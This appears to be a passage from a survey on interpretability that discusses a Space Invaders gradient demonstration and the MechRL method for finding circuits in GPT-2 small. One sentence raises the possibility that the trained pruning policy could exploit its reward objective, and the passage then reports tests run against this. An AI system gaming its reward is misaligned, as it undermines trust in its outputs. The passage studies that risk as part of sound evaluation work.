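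Maier and colleagues give a demonstration from Space Invaders. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. But the program stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which has no useful derivative, so the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero. A gradient map would therefore show the joystick as having no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the whole-number step with a smooth approximation, the whole gradient fell on the cannon. In the reverse direction, from the cannon's rightward movement back to the joystick, the gradient was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left, and zero for up and down.

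The demonstration shows that a method can give a precise but completely wrong answer, and that the error is obvious when the machine's workings are known. But Maier and colleagues could repair the gradient because they knew where it had broken. Someone studying an unfamiliar agent would have no reason to distrust the zero. Maier and colleagues also say they have not yet ranked attribution methods or studied an agent that learned to play. A useful next step would be to train an interpreter to select the bytes of memory that determine part of the screen, and compare its selection with the machine's design.

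*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) checks a learned interpreter against a partly understood system, the language model GPT-2 small. Only the interpreter is trained by reinforcement learning. It searches for a *circuit*, a small part of the model's internal network that produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right pronoun. An attribution method first selects 3,000 candidates from the model's roughly 32,000 internal connections. A policy trained with PPO then removes some of these in steps and determines when to stop.

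The program replaces the signal in each removed connection with the signal from a similar text that calls for a different answer, which is a more natural filler than zero. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{cut}}}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit, and $D_{\text{cut}}$ is its value when every connection is cut. The policy earns reward for removing connections and loses reward if $f$ falls below a target. This is the same trade-off between preserving behaviour and showing less that SSINet makes with pixels, so the policy could also exploit its objective.

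Khadka tested for this with seven behaviours that the policy had not trained on:

- Earlier researchers had identified the components responsible for six of the behaviours. The policy's circuits contained 42 of these 44 components.
- Disabling the circuit and keeping the rest of the model reduced faithfulness to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour depended on the circuit.
- Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00, so keeping the same number of connections was not enough.

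The random circuits are easy to beat, because a few hundred random connections are unlikely to form a working path through the model. As a stricter test, Khadka also compared the policy's circuits with circuits of the same size built from the connections the attribution method ranked highest. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours, so the policy did more than copy that ranking.

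Finding 42 of 44 known components is less impressive than it sounds, because the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections in a network of only 158 components. Circuits that large would include many of the known components by chance, and including unnecessary ones doesn't lower the count. The known components are also less certain than the Atari's design, because researchers identified them through experiments that replaced internal signals in much the same way.

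The size of the circuits shows the interpreter's influence most clearly. ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time, found smaller circuits than the policy did for nine of ten behaviours. For multiple-choice questions, ACDC kept 217 connections, while the policy kept 700 even after further training on that behaviour. The two circuits were almost equally faithful (0.94 and 0.93). GPT-2 can therefore produce the behaviour with far fewer than 700 connections, so the larger circuit partly reflects how the policy prunes.
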